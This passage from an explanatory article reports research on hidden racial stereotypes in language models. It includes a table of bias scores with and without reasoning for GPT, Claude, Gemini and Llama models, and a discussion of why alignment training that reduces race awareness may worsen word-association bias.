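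| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning removed about 70% of the measured bias in Claude but had almost no effect on Gemini or Llama. The OpenAI comparison is between two separate models, so some of the difference between them may come from how OpenAI trained them. Llama had no built-in reasoning, so Apsel and Jones told it to think step by step. All these models are well behind the leading systems of late 2026.

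When Apsel and Jones ran a similar test on neutral words that tend to appear in good or bad contexts, such as "restore" and "cause", reasoning did not weaken the associations. This suggests that the stereotypes remain in the model and that reasoning lets it apply what it has learned about avoiding prejudice. The reduction in stereotyping was largest for links between race and guilt, which are widely recognised as harmful, and smallest for skin tone, where words such as "dark" have other common meanings.

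*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which Hofmann and Bai co-wrote, offers a possible explanation. It reports that training chat models to behave well increases bias in word associations because it makes the models less aware of race. If a model does not treat "black" as a reference to people, it is unlikely to apply what it has learned about racism. Hofmann and colleagues' earlier comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 found no significant change in hidden stereotypes, so the effect may depend on the model and the test. But if Sun and colleagues are right, developers who try to make a model ignore race, at any stage, could make this kind of bias worse.
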